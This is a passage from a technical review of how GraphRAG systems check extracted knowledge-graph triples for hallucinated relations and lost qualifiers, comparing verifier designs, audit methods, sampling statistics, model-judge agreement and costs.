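The method needs a fixed list of relations and labelled examples of each, which a system that answers arbitrary questions usually lacks. It also can't learn about lost qualifiers from its current training examples, which are unrelated pairs that received a relation. A model could write checks from a collection of triples with missing conditions, such as whether a sentence about a permission contains "provided" or "unless", but Ming and colleagues didn't test this.

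### Schema and ontology checks

If an ontology requires "headquartered in" to connect an organization to a place, a program can reject (Region X, headquartered in, Bank A) without calling a model. It will accept (Bank A, headquartered in, Region X), because a bank is an organization and a region is a place. Because both names belong to companies, it will also accept (Group B, subsidiary of, Bank A), which reverses the ownership.

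In the SemRepGS results, many false triples fit the schema. Before extraction, a medical ontology ruled out relations that didn't suit the types of the two entities, leaving about three candidates per pair. GPT-5-mini with a plain prompt still got just 53.4% of its asserted relations right.

Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text*, combine an ontology with checks on wording. Their system extracts triples with three prompts. One searches step by step, one lists what each relation can connect and requires a quotation, and one uses a looser format to find more triples. A program then accepts a triple if it passes any of three filters:

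- **Agreement:** at least two prompts produced the triple, and both names closely match the text.
- **Quotation:** the triple's subject, relation and object all appear in its supporting quotation.
- **Fallback:** the names loosely match the text.

The fallback filter hardly checks the relation. It gives 0.5 for finding the subject, 0.4 for finding the object and up to 0.1 for overlapping words. Any relation between two names in the passage therefore scores at least 0.9, so (Bank A, headquartered in, Region X) would pass unless the threshold were above 0.9.

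Tiwari and colleagues tested the filters with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of short sentences. With all three prompts, adding the filters raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.69 on DBpedia-WebNLG and from 0.52 to 0.54 on Wikidata-TekGen. But leaving out the prompt that requires quotations gave 0.68 on DBpedia-WebNLG without filters, and the step-by-step prompt alone reached 0.54 on Wikidata-TekGen. The filters seem mainly to remove noise that the extra prompts added.

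The "relation hallucination" rate on DBpedia-WebNLG fell from 8% to 2%, but this measure counts only relations that aren't in the ontology. It would miss one of the paper's own examples, the triple (Albert Einstein, nationality, Swiss), whose source sentence describes Einstein's birth in Ulm and his work in physics. The triple is true and its types are right, so only a comparison with the sentence can show that it is unsupported. A separate measure, the share of objects missing from the text, would catch this triple because the word "Swiss" isn't in the sentence. The filters reduced that share from 15% to 5% on Wikidata-TekGen. This measure would not catch the Bank A headquarters triple, because both of its names are in the source.

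A schema could require a condition field for every permission and allow "none stated" as a value, which would at least make a missing condition visible.

### Searching for outside evidence

Some verifiers look for evidence beyond the source passage. In *AgentKGV*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that decides whether a triple is true. The agent can answer from memory or search a collection of documents. Documents rarely use the same words as a triple, so the agent rewrites its query as it searches. For (Hamlet, written by, Shakespeare), it might search for "Hamlet author". It can take up to eight turns.

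The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B. Heo and colleagues first trained it on successful examples from a larger model, then rewarded it for correct verdicts and penalized every search after the first. The second stage cut the average number of searches per triple from 3.24 to 1.63 with no loss of accuracy.

The main test used 999 triples with relations that were rare in the training data. Half were made false by replacing the object with a similar one. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false triples. The same model without the extra training scored 0.656 from memory and 0.777 with a single search, and the full AgentKGV system scored 0.871.

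AgentKGV did much worse on real extraction errors. On 451 triples from a Korean company's graph, 114 of them wrong, its macro-F1 was 0.608. Its F1 for detecting wrong triples was 0.422, compared with 0.40 for a program that rejects every triple. The Korean test also differed in language, subject and search engine, so the change from artificial to real errors may not explain the whole drop. Still, a high score on artificial errors is a poor guide to how well a verifier will detect real ones.

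In *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification*, Ma, Ou and colleagues (2026) combine outside evidence with a schema. Their agent, SHARP, first plans its investigation using the definition of the relation and similar cases from a store of 200 manually refined examples. It can then look up definitions, neighbouring triples and paths in the graph, or search Wikipedia and the web. It adjusts the plan as evidence comes in.

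SHARP's average accuracy was 87.1% on triples from the database Freebase and 93.6% on triples from Wikidata. Half of the triples in each test set were false, so guessing would score about 50%. To make the false triples, the researchers swapped one entity for another of the same type, so a simple type check could not have caught them. But these errors are also artificial, because an extractor more often takes two names from the same passage and gets the relation between them wrong.

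AgentKGV and SHARP both test truth instead of faithfulness, so they should accept the headquarters triple if it happens to be true. They could also reject a faithful triple from a private company file because no other document confirms it. Their main advantage is that searching other sources might expose a false source, such as a planted page that names the wrong tomb for Leonardo.

When a triple has lost a qualifier, an outside search could find another copy of the rule that includes the volatility limit, or a short summary that omits the limit and seems to confirm the bad triple. Neither study tested triples with missing conditions.

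Outside facts can also go to the extractor instead of the verifier, but Ming and colleagues found little benefit. Adding information from medical databases to GPT-5-mini's prompt raised F1 on SemRepGS from 65.4 to 65.5, and the databases had direct information about the relation for only 7% of pairs. When the researchers replaced the relation labels in that information with wrong ones, F1 fell to 64.3.

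### Attaching a source sentence to each triple

A system can give the answering model source text to help it correct for bad triples, instead of removing them. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, TCR-QF. It builds a graph in advance and selects triples that look useful for the question. For each one, it joins the subject, relation and object into a short phrase and compares that phrase with every sentence in the documents that mention either entity. The answering model then reads each triple together with its most similar sentence.

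TCR-QF also extracts new triples at query time. After each attempted answer, the model lists the information still missing, searches the documents for it and adds the facts it finds to the graph. The researchers tested the two parts separately with GPT-4o-mini on 1,200 questions from each dataset. The table shows exact matches with the reference answer.

| Version | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
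| Triples only | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| With source sentences | 48.1% | 49.4% |
| With new triples | 56.8% | 51.5% |
| With both | 59.8% | 55.8% |

Attaching one sentence to each triple raised the score by seven or eight points. This brought a system that used only triples roughly level with Microsoft's GraphRAG, which also retrieves text (48.5% and 49.5%). The sentences may have supplied missing conditions or answers that the extractor had missed, and the test doesn't separate the two. Extracting new triples helped more on both datasets, particularly on 2WikiMultihopQA, so missing facts were probably a bigger problem there than missing context.

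TCR-QF doesn't check whether triples are true or remove false ones. Over ten rounds on 2WikiMultihopQA, it added 10,606 relations, about nine per question, and filtered out only duplicates. If the graph contains the Bank A headquarters triple, the answering model receives it alongside a sentence that doesn't support it and has to detect the mismatch.

The method of choosing a sentence could also miss qualifiers. The search phrase comes from the triple, so if the triple has lost its condition, the phrase has too. "Bank A is permitted in Region X" may match a loose summary better than the full rule. The search would also miss a condition in the next sentence. An extractor that records the source sentence with each triple makes this search unnecessary.

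### Using the graph to find passages

A2RAG depends on its triples even less. It uses the graph only as a map for finding passages and writes the answer from the passages themselves, in these steps:

1. The system compares the question with a short summary of each document. If nothing is similar enough, it declines to answer or responds without retrieval.
2. It searches the part of the graph around the entities in the question. If the evidence is insufficient, it looks for entities that link them, and as a last resort it ranks nodes across the whole graph.
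3. It collects the source passages attached to the most relevant nodes, and a model writes an answer from them.
4. Three checks test the result. The passages must be relevant to the question, they must support the answer, and the answer must resolve the question.
5. If a check fails, the system rewrites the question to address that failure and tries again, typically two or three times at most. If it still fails, it declines to answer.

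Starting with a small search saves effort because many questions are easy. In the researchers' data, which included questions from a currency-trading platform, about 60% needed only simple retrieval.

A2RAG raised Recall@2, the share of needed evidence in the top two results, by 9.9 points on HotpotQA and 11.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA. It used about half the tokens and time of methods that alternate between searching and reasoning. These are good results for the retriever, but Recall@2 doesn't measure how well the answer check works.

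For the Bank A question, even the faulty permission triple would lead the search to the trading rule, where the answering model could read the volatility limit. A false triple can still lead the search to the wrong passages, though the relevance check may detect this.

The answer check can also miss a lost qualifier. The test for support starts from the answer and looks for evidence in the passages, so a lenient version could accept "Bank A may make high-leverage trades in Region X" without the volatility limit. The test for whether the answer resolves the question doesn't use the passages. It could catch an answer that ignores a 3% volatility figure in the question, but if the question doesn't mention volatility, nothing in the test's input would show that a limit is missing.

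A2RAG needs longer prompts than a system that answers from triples alone, and its checks can add several model calls to a difficult question. It also needs a graph built in advance. A query-time system could apply the same principle more simply by using newly extracted triples to select passages and answering only from them.

### Leaving out relations altogether

LinearRAG, by Zhuang and colleagues, builds a graph of entities, sentences and passages without extracting relations. An edge means only that a sentence or passage mentions an entity. A small language-processing program finds the entities, so building the graph requires no calls to a large language model. This cut indexing time by more than 77%.

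The graph still has to connect facts from different passages. LinearRAG does this by spreading a score from one entity to another through the sentences they share:

aₜ = max(Mᵀ(σ ⊙ (M aₜ₋₁)), aₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ lists the score of every entity after round t. M is a table with a 1 wherever a sentence mentions an entity and a 0 elsewhere, and Mᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. σ lists how similar each sentence is to the question, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. In each round, a sentence gets the total score of the entities it mentions, multiplied by its similarity to the question, and passes the result back to those entities. An entity keeps its old score if that is higher.

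The question about the tomb of the Mona Lisa's painter can illustrate LinearRAG's scoring, with invented similarities. "Mona Lisa" starts with a score of 1. A sentence naming da Vinci as the painter has a similarity of 0.8, so da Vinci gets 0.8. In the next round, a sentence about his burial has a similarity of 0.7, so the Chapel of Saint-Hubert gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A sentence about his death has a similarity of 0.5, so Amboise gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, LinearRAG keeps the chapel and drops Amboise, although no one has extracted a "buried in" relation.

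LinearRAG then ranks passages by combining these scores with each passage's similarity to the question. The answering model reads the top passages in full. Zhuang and colleagues report that LinearRAG retrieved and answered better than competing systems on four datasets. Like Wu and colleagues, they found that graph-based systems often retrieve irrelevant text. In their preliminary tests on medical questions, relevance scores for the retrieved text ranged from 37% to 55% for GraphRAG systems such as LightRAG and HippoRAG, compared with 63% for ordinary RAG.

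LinearRAG's graph has no extracted relations, so it can't contain a hallucinated one or lose a qualifier. The answering model can still make both errors when it reads the passages. It may wrongly infer that a bank has its head office in the region where it trades, or miss the word "provided". LinearRAG also gives up the benefits of triples, such as listing every company that Group B owns or showing a user each step in a chain of facts. A passage that states a condition without naming the relevant entity may also be hard to find.

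LinearRAG's savings come mostly from indexing a large collection. If a search has already returned five short passages, the simplest way to avoid relation extraction is to give those passages to the answering model. Any pipeline that extracts triples at query time should be compared with that option, especially since Seo and colleagues found that writing out a graph first usually lowered accuracy in their small models.

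### Matching the checks to the errors

None of the studies above measured how many lost qualifiers a verifier catches. The last column therefore describes what each design should do, given what it compares.

| Check or design | What it compares | Hallucinated relation | Lost qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple scoring (DEG-RAG) | Triple with the model's general knowledge | Catches implausible ones | Usually misses it |
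| Entailment model | Triple with its passage | Should catch it | Catches it if strict, but can't repair it |
| Learned rules (ANCHOR-RE) | Relation with its sentence and past errors | Catches some | Has no rules for it |
| Schema check | Entity types with an ontology | Catches ill-typed ones | Misses it unless the schema requires the field |
| Outside search (AgentKGV, SHARP) | Triple with other sources | Catches false ones, accepts true but unsupported ones | Depends on the sources it finds |
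| TCR-QF | Nothing; attaches a sentence to the triple | Leaves it in the prompt | Restores it if the attached sentence contains it |
| A2RAG | Answer with retrieved passages | Mostly keeps it out of the answer | Restores it in the text, but the answer may still omit it |
| LinearRAG | Nothing; extracts no relations | Only the answering model can add one | Only the answering model can lose it |

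## Measuring whether the check works and what it costs

A verifier that does well in one study may do worse on other texts or with another model, so anyone who adds one to a question-answering system has to measure how well it works in that system.

### Auditing a verifier by hand

An audit compares the verifier's decisions with the judgement of people who have read the passages. *TripleGrader* (2026), which presents a tool for this work, describes annotators who read the source sentence and judge whether a triple captures the relationship accurately and completely. Accuracy and completeness need separate labels here, because (Bank A, permitted in, Region X) goes wrong mainly on completeness. For each triple, an annotator could answer these questions:

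1. Does the passage state or imply this relation, in this direction?
2. What conditions, dates, exceptions or other limits does the passage put on it?
3. Does the triple omit any of those limits or get them wrong, and does that change the meaning?

Annotators should answer question 2 from the passage before they compare it with the triple, so that they don't overlook a missing limit. The experts in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) also counted missing detail as an error. When they checked links between biomedical terms and reference concepts, they marked a link wrong if a more specific concept existed.

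The labels then show what each of the verifier's decisions was worth:

| What the annotators found | Verifier keeps the triple | Verifier repairs it | Verifier drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful triple | Correct | Harmless only if the meaning stays the same | False rejection |
| Hallucinated relation | Missed error | Caught, if the passage states the new relation | Caught |
| Lost qualifier | Missed error | Caught, if the repair restores the right limit | Bad triple gone, but so is the fact |

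Evaluations need to count corrections and deletions separately, because the total number of errors fixed can rise while the number of corrections falls. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, simulated reviewers who could review only 20% of the facts that GPT-4.1 had extracted. When a model's check of the source text helped choose which facts to review, the number of errors fixed rose from 1,658 to 1,685, but the number fixed by correcting the fact instead of deleting it fell from 345 to 288.

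The sample has to come from the extractor's raw output, since a sample of triples that passed the check can't reveal false rejections. If the verifier drops only a few per cent of triples, it makes sense to sample the dropped ones separately and weight the results. Annotators shouldn't see the verifier's decision. In *GRID* (2026), which builds graphs from security reports, reviewers recorded whether they agreed with a model's label. This method is quick, but seeing the label may influence the reviewers.

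Two people should label some of the same triples, to show how much the labels depend on the annotator. *TripleGrader* suggests using grades, for example from 0 to 10, to record partial correctness. It measures agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

### How much a sample can show

Suppose annotators check 300 triples that the verifier kept and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The audit therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%.

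The Wald interval, the most common formula for a margin of error, is misleading here because it shrinks to a single point when every item in the sample is correct (*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, 2026). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compared the Wald interval with the Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals and found the other three to be reasonable choices.

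The share of errors that the verifier catches is harder to estimate, because the estimate uses only the false triples in the sample. If 2.4% of triples are false, as in DualGraph, a random sample of 300 contains about seven false ones. Even if the sample contained ten and the verifier caught eight, the Wilson interval would run from 49% to 94%.

An auditor can create more test errors, for instance by deleting the conditions from correct triples. AgentKGV did much worse on real errors than on artificial ones, so such a test may overstate how well the verifier works. However, deleting a condition closely resembles the real error.

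Errors can cluster within a paragraph, so it is also better to sample a few triples from many passages than many triples from a few passages. Lin and colleagues allow for this clustering by resampling whole documents when they calculate their margins of error.

### When a check removes more true facts than false ones

Suppose an extractor writes 1,000 triples and 100 are false. The verifier catches 80% of the false triples and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. It drops 80 false triples and 45 true ones, which raises precision from 90% to 97.7%. Now suppose a better extractor writes 1,000 triples, of which 24 are false, and the verifier stays the same.

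| | 100 false triples | 24 false triples |
|---|---|---|
| Precision before the check | 90.0% | 97.6% |
| False triples dropped | 80 | 19 |
| True triples dropped | 45 | 49 |
| False triples left | 20 | 5 |
| Precision after the check | 97.7% | 99.5% |

With the better extractor, the verifier discards about 49 true facts to remove 19 false ones. Precision still rises, so a team that measured only precision would think the check was working well.

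In general, let f be the share of triples that are false, c the share of false triples the verifier catches, and r the share of true triples it rejects. It drops more true triples than false ones when

f < r / (c + r)

With c = 0.8 and r = 0.05, the threshold is 5.9%. Many strong extractors may already be below it, judging by the error rates in earlier sections.

The climate pipeline in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* shows the same pattern on a larger scale. In its last step, a model validator reads each triple with its evidence and accepts or rejects it. The validator received 27,900 triples, 94.7% of which a model judge rated correct. It rejected 4,573, which raised precision to 99.0%, but the judge rated 3,342 of the rejected triples correct. These figures imply that the validator rejected about 84% of the false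 triples and about 13% of the true ones. People who labelled a sample rated 79% of its rejected triples valid, compared with the judge's 73% for all rejected triples.

One of those rejections was borderline. The evidence described an upgrade of "the land surface model" to a version called CLM4.0, without naming the climate model it belonged to. The validator couldn't confirm the link from that sentence, but annotators accepted it. A validator can therefore wrongly reject a relation when it is given too little context.

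The check can be worth running even when the error rate is low, because keeping a false triple may do more harm than losing a true one. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold in the example falls from 5.9% to about 0.6%, and the check is worthwhile even with the better extractor. The difference in harm could easily be that large for a compliance rule, but probably not for a list of tourist sights.

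A system can also reduce the information it loses to false rejections. It can send the 68 rejected triples to a second verifier and drop only those that both reject. If the second verifier has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the system drops about 15 false triples and only two true ones. Two prompts to the same model are unlikely to be that independent. Alternatively, the system can replace a rejected triple with the passage it came from, so that a false rejection adds some reading but loses no information.

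### Automatic scores

Human audits are slow, so developers often use scores that a program can calculate. In *GraphMERT* (2025), Belova, Xiao and colleagues use two such scores to evaluate a medical graph about diabetes.

FActScore\* is the share of triples that a judge model accepts after reading each one with its source text. The prompt requires the text to support the triple, the relation to suit the two entities, and the triple to add medically meaningful information. A rejected triple may therefore be unsupported, badly formed, or trivial.

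ValidityScore is the share of triples that a judge calls valid when given a list of them. The judge doesn't see the source text, so the score can't measure faithfulness. It is closer to the plausibility check in DEG-RAG. It can still catch misused relations, such as one that gives "urban area" as the place in the body where diabetes occurs.

Both scores depend heavily on the judge:

| Score and graph | Qwen3-32B as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge |
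|---|---|---|
| FActScore\*, GraphMERT's graph | 69.8% | 79.7% |
| FActScore\*, Qwen3-32B's graph | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| ValidityScore, GraphMERT's graph | 68.7% | 81.3% |
| ValidityScore, Qwen3-32B's graph | 43.0% | 66.0% |
| ValidityScore, triples from an expert-built medical vocabulary | 53.4% | 82.5% |

The judges all scored GraphMERT's graph higher than Qwen's, so the scores are useful for comparing systems, but they are much less reliable as error rates. Qwen accepted barely half of the triples that came from the expert-built vocabulary, and the rest were unlikely to be wrong.

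Missing verdicts can also distort the scores. Belova and colleagues changed the FActScore\* prompt to accept general medical truths as well as supported facts, which should have raised Gemini's score for Qwen's graph. The score instead fell from 49.1% to 44.3%, because the share of triples without a clear yes-or-no verdict rose from 9% to 25%.

TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026), in *TRIAGE*, propose a larger set of measures for GraphRAG. Their Triple Confidence Score comes from the probabilities that the extractor assigned to the n tokens (words or parts of words) of a triple as it wrote them:

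confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This measures how predictable the wording was to the model. A guess such as (Bank A, headquartered in, Region X) could score well because it is familiar, which would also be why the extractor made it.

Lin and colleagues tested a similar score, the total log-probability of a triple's tokens. They measured how often each method ranked a wrong fact as riskier than a right one, where 50% is chance. The rate was 63% for token probabilities, 75% to 79% for asking the extractor to state its confidence, and 78% to 85% for a separate model that read the source.

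TRIAGE's Evidence Attribution Rate is the share of triples that come with evidence text. It doesn't test whether the text supports the triple, but the framework's entailment ratio does. The proof of concept covered retrieval and answering, so it doesn't show how well any of these extraction scores detects errors.

### Do model judges agree with people?

Several studies had people label some of the triples that a model had judged. *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and had 100 triples labelled by hand. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 for whether the relation was correct and 0.78 for whether the cited passage supported it. *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72 to 0.80 on documents about Ethernet switches, and lists the judge's hallucinations among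 the causes of disagreement.

In the climate study, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with three annotators on 1,000 triples with kappas of 0.64 to 0.70, about the same as the annotators' agreement with one another (0.62 to 0.69). The labels matched on at least 95% of triples, but much of that agreement could arise by chance because most triples were correct. Gemini and one annotator matched on 95.0% of triples, and their kappa of 0.64 implies chance agreement of about 86%.

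Even a fairly good judge can miss many errors. In *GRID*, people agreed with the judge on 80.6% of 191 triples but rejected 12.4% of the triples it had accepted.

The measured error rate also depends on the judging procedure. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) used three models to check triples against the web. Two wrote their own search queries and labelled 1.7% and 1.4% of the triples false. The third used fixed queries and labelled 19.9% false, though it labelled about as many triples true as the other two did. Those two labelled many of the doubtful triples "plausible", a label the third never used.

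Prompt wording can have a similar effect. The climate pipeline used Gemini 2.5 Flash both to validate triples and to score the results, with different prompts. With the scoring prompt, the model accepted 73% of the triples it had rejected as the validator. The study also reports that Gemini matched the annotators' majority vote on 97.7% of triples, but that figure can't describe the validator, because the validator rejected 16% of the triples it read and people disagreed with most of those rejections. An agreement figure applies to one model with one prompt, and a team that changes either should measure agreement again.

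A judge from the same model family as the extractor may also miss the same errors. If both treat "provided" as a minor detail, the judge will accept (Bank A, permitted in, Region X) and the audit will record no error. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues mention the related risk that a judge prefers its own family's output. Qwen3-32B judged its own graph more strictly than Gemini did, so this preference isn't inevitable. But strictness about badly formed relations doesn't show that a model would notice a condition it had just left out. Using a different model as judge should reduce the risk, but human labels are still the only direct test.

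All these agreement figures are for whether a triple is correct or supported. None is for whether it has lost a qualifier.

Human-made benchmark labels also contain errors. When Lin and colleagues had models review facts that a benchmark counted as wrong, the models judged 16% to 21% of them to be supported by the document but missing from the labels. A verifier that dropped those facts would get credit for catching errors.

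### Model calls, waiting time and money

Suppose a system extracts 40 triples from five passages, eight from each. With chain-of-verification, each triple needs two answers and a comparison. If a template supplies the questions, the number of model calls depends on how the system groups them:

| Arrangement | Calls to answer | Calls to compare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question in its own prompt | 80 | 40 | 120 |
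| Both questions about a triple together | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| All questions about a passage together | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Everything together | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Separate prompts, but only for three triples | 6 | 3 | 9 |

A search for missed facts adds at least one call, and each repaired triple needs another check. Grouping questions by passage seems a sensible start because it keeps the draft hidden and needs only ten calls. In the original tests of CoVe, answering the questions together worked about as well as answering them separately. But nobody has compared the two on extracted triples, and a model that answers 16 questions at once may give less attention to each.

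Running calls in parallel can keep the wait short even when there are many of them. If each call takes two seconds, 120 calls would take four minutes one after another, but only about four seconds if the system runs all the answers in parallel and then all the comparisons. Each round takes as long as its slowest call. If 1% of calls are unusually slow, a round of 80 will contain at least one slow call 55% of the time.

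The system therefore needs a time limit and a rule for checks that don't finish. Lin and colleagues kept a fact when its check failed, which is reasonable if a person may review it later. A live system would be safer if it also gave the answering model the passage.

Published costs for checking are low. The climate pipeline's validator made 27,900 calls for about $3, while extraction cost about $400. At that price per call, 120 calls would cost just over one cent. The ratio of checking cost to extraction cost is less likely to hold at query time, because the climate extractor was a larger model that read entire papers, whereas a query-time extractor may need only one call for each short passage. Checking every triple separately could then cost more than extracting them.

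Much of the token use comes from repeating the passage in every prompt. Lin and colleagues found that one yes/no check used 623 to 672 tokens per fact, or about 26,000 for 40 facts. They also tried more specialised checks, including one on the relation and one that looked for evidence first. These used 22% more tokens than a pair of general checks and were no better at finding errors. The relations tested had no qualifiers, so this result isn't a reason to leave out the question about limits.

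### Choosing which triples to check

The easiest way to save many calls is to check only the triples that the answer uses. The model drafts an answer and lists the triples it used, and the system checks those. If one fails, the system repairs or removes it, and the model drafts the answer again. If the answer uses three triples, this takes nine calls instead of 120.

Checking only the triples that the model lists as support for its answer can miss errors. A triple that the extractor never wrote can't appear on the list, and the model may rely on a triple without listing it. A false triple may also have already sent a second search to the wrong passages, so for questions that need several searches, the system should check a triple before using it to write the next query.

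If there are still too many triples to check, the system can rank them by risk. The extractor's stated confidence takes almost no extra computation to collect, and it was a better guide than token probabilities in tests by Lin and colleagues. Careful ranking matters more when errors are rare. More than half of the facts in those tests were wrong, so almost any ranking found plenty of errors near the top. When the researchers removed wrong facts until 80% of the rest were right, the number of extra errors found by using a source check to choose the riskiest tenth rose from 9 to 56 for GPT-4.1's facts and from none to 22 for a Qwen model's.

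A program could check for lost qualifiers without a model call by flagging any triple that lacks a word such as "unless", "provided", "until" or "not" found in its source sentence. This is a suggestion without published results, and it would raise many false alarms and miss conditions in neighbouring sentences. It could still help decide which triples get the question about limits.

### Declining to answer

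If a triple that the answer needs fails the check and the system can't repair it, the system can answer from the passage, search again, or decline. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues suggest deciding this before the model writes an answer. If the retrieved graph lacks the entities in the question, or has no path between them, the system switches to another retrieval method or adds a warning. In their proof of concept, a capable model sometimes answered from memory when retrieval had missed the evidence, so the answer alone didn't reveal the failure.

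Such a test wouldn't help with the Bank A question. The permission triple and the false head-office triple both connect the bank to the region, so the graph looks complete in either case. The decision to decline also has to depend on the result of the source check.

An evaluation should report both how many questions the system answered and how many of those answers were wrong, since a system that declines nearly everything will make few errors. A system that declines to answer can still give the user something useful. If it can't confirm what the volatility condition means for a particular trade, it can quote the rule and let the compliance officer decide.
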